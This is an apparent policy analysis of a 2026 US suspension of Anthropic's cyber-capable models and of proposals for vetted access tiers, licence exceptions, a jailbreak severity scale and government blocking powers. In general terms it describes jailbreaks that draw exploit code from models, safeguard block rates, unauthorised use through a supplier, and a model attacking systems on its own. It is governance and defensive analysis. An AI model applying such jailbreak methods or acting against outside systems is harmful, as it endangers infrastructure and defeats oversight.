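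BIS still has a better argument about chips than about models. A chip is a physical export, and BIS has long set conditions on how buyers use such items. The new rule extends those conditions to renting the chip out. When a programmer in Toronto uses Fable 5 on a server in the United States, nobody has exported anything comparable, so BIS can't simply apply the chip rule's reasoning to her. The rule also does not define "remote access."

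One part of the rule does concern AI models. According to WilmerHale, an exporter may have to check whether a data centre's direct customers are training or providing AI models for a company in a restricted country. An American developer that runs its model in a foreign data centre and sells access to Chinese businesses could therefore create a licensing problem for the centre. This provision limits how the chips are used, and it wouldn't affect Canadians.

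The November rule also removed the control-list entry for model weights, but this gives developers little protection, since BIS can still send a letter like the one in June. The rule at least specifies the restricted countries and the amount of computing power, so companies can work out in advance whether it applies to them, which no developer could have done with the order of 12 June.

### Whether users moved to open models

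A vetted user who fears another suspension could switch to an open model and keep a copy that the government cannot switch off. If many users did this, the government would lose influence over the people it most wants to supervise, and the developers with the best safeguards would lose customers.

This became more plausible on 17 July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. CNBC reported that the model had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 and beat them on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, who had defended the June order as a White House adviser, called the news "concerning" and wrote that the United States could lose the AI race if it got bogged down in rules that others would not follow.

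Several experts expected the framework to help Chinese developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that it could give Chinese open models a "boost". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, thought the framework was never the right tool for dealing with them, since it depends on developers wanting to cooperate with the US government.

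These are predictions, and none of the three gave figures on what users did. Kimi K3's test results show that a good alternative existed, but companies don't choose a model only by its scores. Better evidence would be records of downloads, usage or purchases from before and after 12 June, preferably for both security teams that lost Mythos 5 and similar teams that never had it. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the suspension from the effect of Kimi K3, which came out less than three weeks after the controls ended and would have attracted users anyway.

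How individual customers behaved in June gives the theory little support. Legion went to court to get Fable 5 back and dropped its case once access was restored. More than a hundred executives asked Lutnick to lift the ban. People who could easily have replaced the model would probably not have gone to this trouble, though some may have arranged a substitute meanwhile. An eighteen-day interruption is also a poor test, because a large company can take longer than that to approve a new supplier. A suspension of several months, or a second one, would give users a much stronger reason to leave.

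Chinese models might also be a less reliable alternative for American companies than they seem. In 2025 the administration considered allowing companies to host such models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches. According to Axios, the Commerce Department also considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence, and security agencies considered a public warning against the models. Any of these measures would mainly affect businesses that answer to lawyers and regulators. A bank would probably delete its copy of Kimi K3 if the government told it to, but a criminal group could keep using the model.

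## Proposals for restricted AI access that can withstand an order

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic asked for a "durable, transparent process" that would give cyber defenders certainty about their access to powerful models. Most published proposals cover whom to admit to a vetted tier, or when a government may stop a model. Few cover what should happen to vetted users while the model is off, so plans for those users have to draw largely on the earlier cases.

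### Checking users before an order arrives

Anthropic shut out Americans on 12 June because it could not tell them from foreigners. A developer could collect users' nationalities when it admits an organisation. Greenberg Traurig gives similar advice on nationality controls, but the details of this proposal are inferred from the June case and from the satellite-imagery portal that cut off only Ukraine.

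Each partner would tell the developer which of its accounts belong to US persons. The developer would store only a yes or no for each account, and the partner would keep the passport records. If the government ordered a suspension of access for foreign nationals, the developer could turn off the accounts marked "no" the same day and leave the others running.

Verifying users' nationality in advance would be fairly easy for a few hundred organisations. It would not be worthwhile for a consumer product, because hundreds of millions of people would have to prove their nationality in case the government repeated an order it has issued once. It also would not help foreign defenders. An American bank could keep the tool for citizens and permanent residents in its New York office, but its engineers in India would lose access.

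### Tiers with separate switches

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic wrote that it expected the model to block risky security work, such as writing exploits, until the company could better limit access to "known good actors". In October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program and created three tiers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

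Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws, and Anthropic aims to answer applicants within a few days. Red Team Access adds authorised test attacks and isn't open to individual researchers. Reviews may take a few weeks, and qualifying organisations get Defense Access while they wait. Specialized Access is for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank networks. Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government, though existing Glasswing members keep access to the models they already use without a new review.

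Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, running each five times with the safeguards for non-members and five times with those for each of the first two tiers, Defense Access and Red Team Access. The non-member safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The Defense Access safeguards blocked 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. The Red Team Access safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34. The operations had several stages, like a real attack, so the 46 blocks don't mean that Defense Access is useless for defence.

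Anthropic presented the tiers as a way to loosen restrictions. The idea that they could limit a suspension's reach is inferred from the June case, in which vetted partners also lost access to Mythos 5 because of a report about Fable 5's safeguards. If the problem lies in one tier's safeguards and the developer can switch off each tier separately, officials can suspend that tier alone. But if someone stole the weights, or the model began attacking outside systems on its own, officials would have good reason to suspend every tier.

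Separate tiers also need staff to review applicants and watch for misuse. Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data, which some companies will dislike. It plans to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control.

A developer could also keep an older model ready for vetted users. This proposal is another inference from the events of June, when some Glasswing members still had Mythos Preview. Partners would have to test their tools on the older model beforehand, and the developer would have to pay for the computers to run it. The fallback would fail if an order covered every model above some level of ability rather than two named products.

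### A standing exception for defenders

Separate switches don't help if the order covers everyone, so defenders would also need an exemption in law. This could be a licence exception written in advance, an idea inferred from the banks' special terms in the 1990s and the projects exempted from the 2014 research pause. BIS would approve organisations for defensive work, and the exception would cover all their staff, whatever their nationality. Lutnick's letter of 26 June did much the same, but only after defenders had lost two weeks.

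BIS can suspend any licence exception without notice. A useful exception would therefore have to limit that power, for example by allowing BIS to remove an organisation only for a reason specific to that organisation. BIS could later rewrite a limit set in its own rules, so Congress would have to enact the limit to make it dependable. The government could then no longer cut off every user at once, however, even if the vetting had failed.

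### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

An exception also needs a fair way to choose who it covers. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 9 October 2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposes two changes to the federal framework that Executive Order 14409 created.

Liu's first proposal is to have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, test models' cyber abilities. The NSA helps write the classified test and also decides which models meet the threshold. Under Liu's proposal, the centres would report that a model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined, and the NSA's director would still decide whether the model meets it.

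According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, policymakers should plan for $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards. These figures are rough, and Liu notes that the Defense Department would have to prepare a formal estimate. She also accepts that another assessor would add time, which could be a serious objection for developers. David Sacks called the cut from a 90-day review to 30 days a "game changer" because laboratories could fit the shorter review around their other preparations, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

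The research centres would be independent of the developers but not of the government, since the Defense Department funds them and the NSA is part of it. They could catch technical mistakes but could do much less about a political decision, and the June order came from the Commerce Department, which is outside this process.

Liu's second proposal is for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners after a period of public comment. An applicant might have to show:

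- a specific job in protecting critical infrastructure that early access would help with;
- enough security to protect the model;
- a public benefit that matches the commercial advantage of early access;
- responsibility for overseeing and logging its own use.

An applicant could be a customer of the developer, but could not be admitted for that reason. Officials would review partners periodically. Liu estimates a one-time cost of $2.5 million, then perhaps less than $1 million a year.

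Her worry about favouritism has a precedent. In 2021 CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry, without publishing clear membership criteria. CISA drew the first members largely from the biggest cloud and security companies, and its own advisory committee later told it to explain how others could join.

Publishing the criteria looks like the better of the two proposals. It would cost little and let a rural hospital find out whether it had any chance of joining. It would also bring the programme closer to ordinary safety regulation. Tech Policy Press points out that drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits all involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that outsiders can eventually review. An attacker could use the criteria to set up a convincing front company, so officials would still need to check each applicant.

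Liu's proposals do not cover what happens to a trusted partner when the government suspends a model. Judging from the cases, a small step would be to publish the grounds for a suspension, its maximum length and the name of the body that hears appeals. Neither the secrecy order George Davida received in 1978 nor Lutnick's letter included any of these.

### The jailbreak severity scale

In June the two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic and its partners have since drafted a scale meant to provide one. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

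Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
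- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps secret gets 0.

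The assessor adds the scores to get a level, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. The assessor can raise the calculated level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but can't lower it.

In one hypothetical finding, a role-playing prompt gets a model to point out a well-known flaw in an old web server that any free scanner would also find. In another, a short prompt posted on a public forum gets the model, on the first attempt, to discover unknown flaws in most major operating systems and write working exploits for them.

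| Axis | Old web server | Operating systems |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, so scoring stops | 4 |
| Breadth | – | Full score |
| Ease of weaponisation | – | Full score |
| Discoverability | – | Full score |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The same answer from a model can score differently at different times. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain from revealing it would be 0.

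Amazon's finding would probably have scored very low on this scale, because weaker models could do the same things. Amazon had also reported it privately, which keeps discoverability low. That was a good reason to spend a few days testing before ordering anything, provided nobody else had found the technique.

Still, the scale alone would probably not have stopped the order. Comparing a finding with other models takes time, and officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models. A low score also would not have shown what the technique might do against harder targets. The draft handles this badly, because it assigns CJS-0 to a technique with no capability gain so far before the assessor considers the technique's breadth. An official could raise the level, but the two sides would then again be arguing about judgement. No level obliges a government to act or to refrain from acting. Anthropic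 has promised only its own response, which for the most severe jailbreaks is to start work on a temporary fix as soon as it confirms the severity.

Developers also have an interest in giving their own models' jailbreaks low scores. On 26 June, the think tank CNAS (2026) proposed that the government set up its own process to collect jailbreak reports, assess their severity and decide on a proportionate response. The NSA and CAISI would also meet developers monthly to track whether attacks or defences were ahead. This would solve much of the problem, because officials who might order a suspension would have a severity score from someone other than the developer.

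Researchers must also be able to report what they find. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 doesn't pay researchers, but it doesn't require them to sign a secrecy agreement and lets them warn other affected developers, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Most other laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released the first version of its own framework for grading jailbreaks. The forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. The framework grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*), which is close to Anthropic's first three axes. It has a better chance of becoming a common standard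 than Anthropic's draft had because several competitors back it, but it is still the industry's own measure.

### Amodei's power to block

Two days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive called for the government to have a stronger power over AI models than it had yet claimed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI models to aircraft, which have to pass safety tests before they can fly. He wants outside testing of the most powerful models for four risks: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block a model or reverse its release if it judged from the tests that the risks were unacceptable. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

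Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would let an agency act on any of four grounds: the developer had not published the required reports or evaluations, the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, the evaluator lacked enough time or access, or an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models. In extreme cases, it could restrict access to a model already in use.

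The framework suggests several limits on this power. The agency might have to go to court to impose a remedy. It could issue provisional orders for imminent catastrophic risks, but these would lapse unless a court upheld them within a set period. The agency might have to rely on the four grounds rather than its own view of the risk. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could get fast court review.

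An agency bound by all these limits could hardly have issued the June order. Amazon's report would not have counted as an independent evaluation, because Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and the framework requires evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer. The agency would also have had to explain why it was leaving similarly capable models alone. If it had obtained a provisional order anyway, the order would have expired unless a judge approved it.

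Automatic expiry is the most useful of these limits. A deadline for officials does much less: in 2025 the government missed its own deadline, and pathogen researchers' projects stayed suspended. The framework doesn't specify how long a provisional order should last. The June suspension lasted eighteen days and ended before any court ruled, so a provisional order would have to expire in less than eighteen days to help a security team.

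However, Anthropic offers the limits as options that policymakers can "mix and match", so Congress could adopt the power to block and leave out the court. The framework also gives vetted users no special protection, but they could argue for a narrower order because it would restrict access only "as needed to reduce catastrophic risks".

Others object to the power itself. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would again accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that protect its own dominance. The framework partly addresses this by covering only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had proposed a milder system in which the evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's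 *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's version would create no new power to abuse, but a government that found a serious danger would still have to rely on something like export law.

### Agreements with allied governments

The June order also cut off foreign partners that American officials had no particular reason to distrust. An agreement signed in advance could name the allied agencies that keep access during a suspension and require the US government to warn them before cutting them off. This proposal is an inference from ENISA's experience in June and from the encryption rule of October 2000, which gave the European Union and eight other countries easier terms. Lori Trahan has made a similar call for Australia to have priority access, but the report of her remarks describes no procedure for a suspension.

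The United States would probably want something in return, such as a say over whom the ally vets and a promise not to share the tool. It would also lose a way to pressure allies, which it may be reluctant to give up after the pause in Ukraine's access to satellite images. Countries without an agreement would be worse off by comparison. An informal agreement might not stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter, so the exemption would also have to be in the export rules.

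### The case for an easy suspension

All these measures make it harder to stop a model quickly, which a government may need to do on the first evening, when officials may know that a safeguard has failed but not how badly. If they wait and the danger is real, attackers may get into hospitals or power grids, and switching the model off later won't undo that, whereas if they act and the danger turns out to be small, most users lose some work and money for a few days. A blanket stop is also simpler than a selective one, which requires lists that somebody has to verify.

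Vetted users are not necessarily safe, and exempting them from a suspension would also exempt people who had bought or borrowed access to restricted systems. Outsiders reportedly used Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems, and UK Biobank's records leaked through approved projects. If the White House was right to suspect that a group linked to China had access to Mythos, a guaranteed exemption for partners could have let that group keep its access while officials tried to work out whose account it was using. If officials had to justify the exclusion in court, they might also have to reveal how they knew about the group.

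This argument strongly supports letting a government start a suspension quickly. It gives weaker support for letting the suspension continue for weeks, because the uncertainty should shrink as people run tests. Besides causing financial losses, a long halt gives attackers more time to discover flaws that defenders would otherwise have found first. According to Help Net Security, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws with Mythos models between April and July, an average of more than 1,000 a day. The count comes from Anthropic and includes flaws that may not have been repaired.

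A durable vetted tier can also entrench large firms, which have the staff to pass the checks and the contacts to learn that the tier exists. Liu warns that officials who choose trusted partners will in effect be choosing winners in the market. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will prefer closed models with the government's approval.

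A suspension would make this worse if large firms kept the tool and their smaller competitors lost it. The suspension might also last longer. The executives who asked Lutnick to lift the June ban might have pushed less hard if their own companies had been exempt. Published criteria would help smaller firms that can meet them, but not a two-person security company that can't afford the audits. A time limit is fairer in this respect because it restores access for everyone.

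One objection to nationality checks is privacy, since a developer that records who is foreign creates a file that thieves or a later government might want. The larger burden falls on foreign staff. Under an order like the one in June, an engineer from Brazil would lose her tools in the middle of a project while her American colleague would not, and employers would soon see Americans as safer to hire. Rozenshtein warns that controls on foreign employees' access would make it very difficult for AI companies to secure the foreign talent they depend on.

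The checks could make such orders more likely. Disruption to Americans was one of the main reasons the June order was so unpopular, and a developer that could exclude only foreigners would remove that objection. If developers keep these records at all, it makes sense to keep them only for the most dangerous tier, and to press for rules that exempt an approved organisation's whole staff so that the records don't have to be used.
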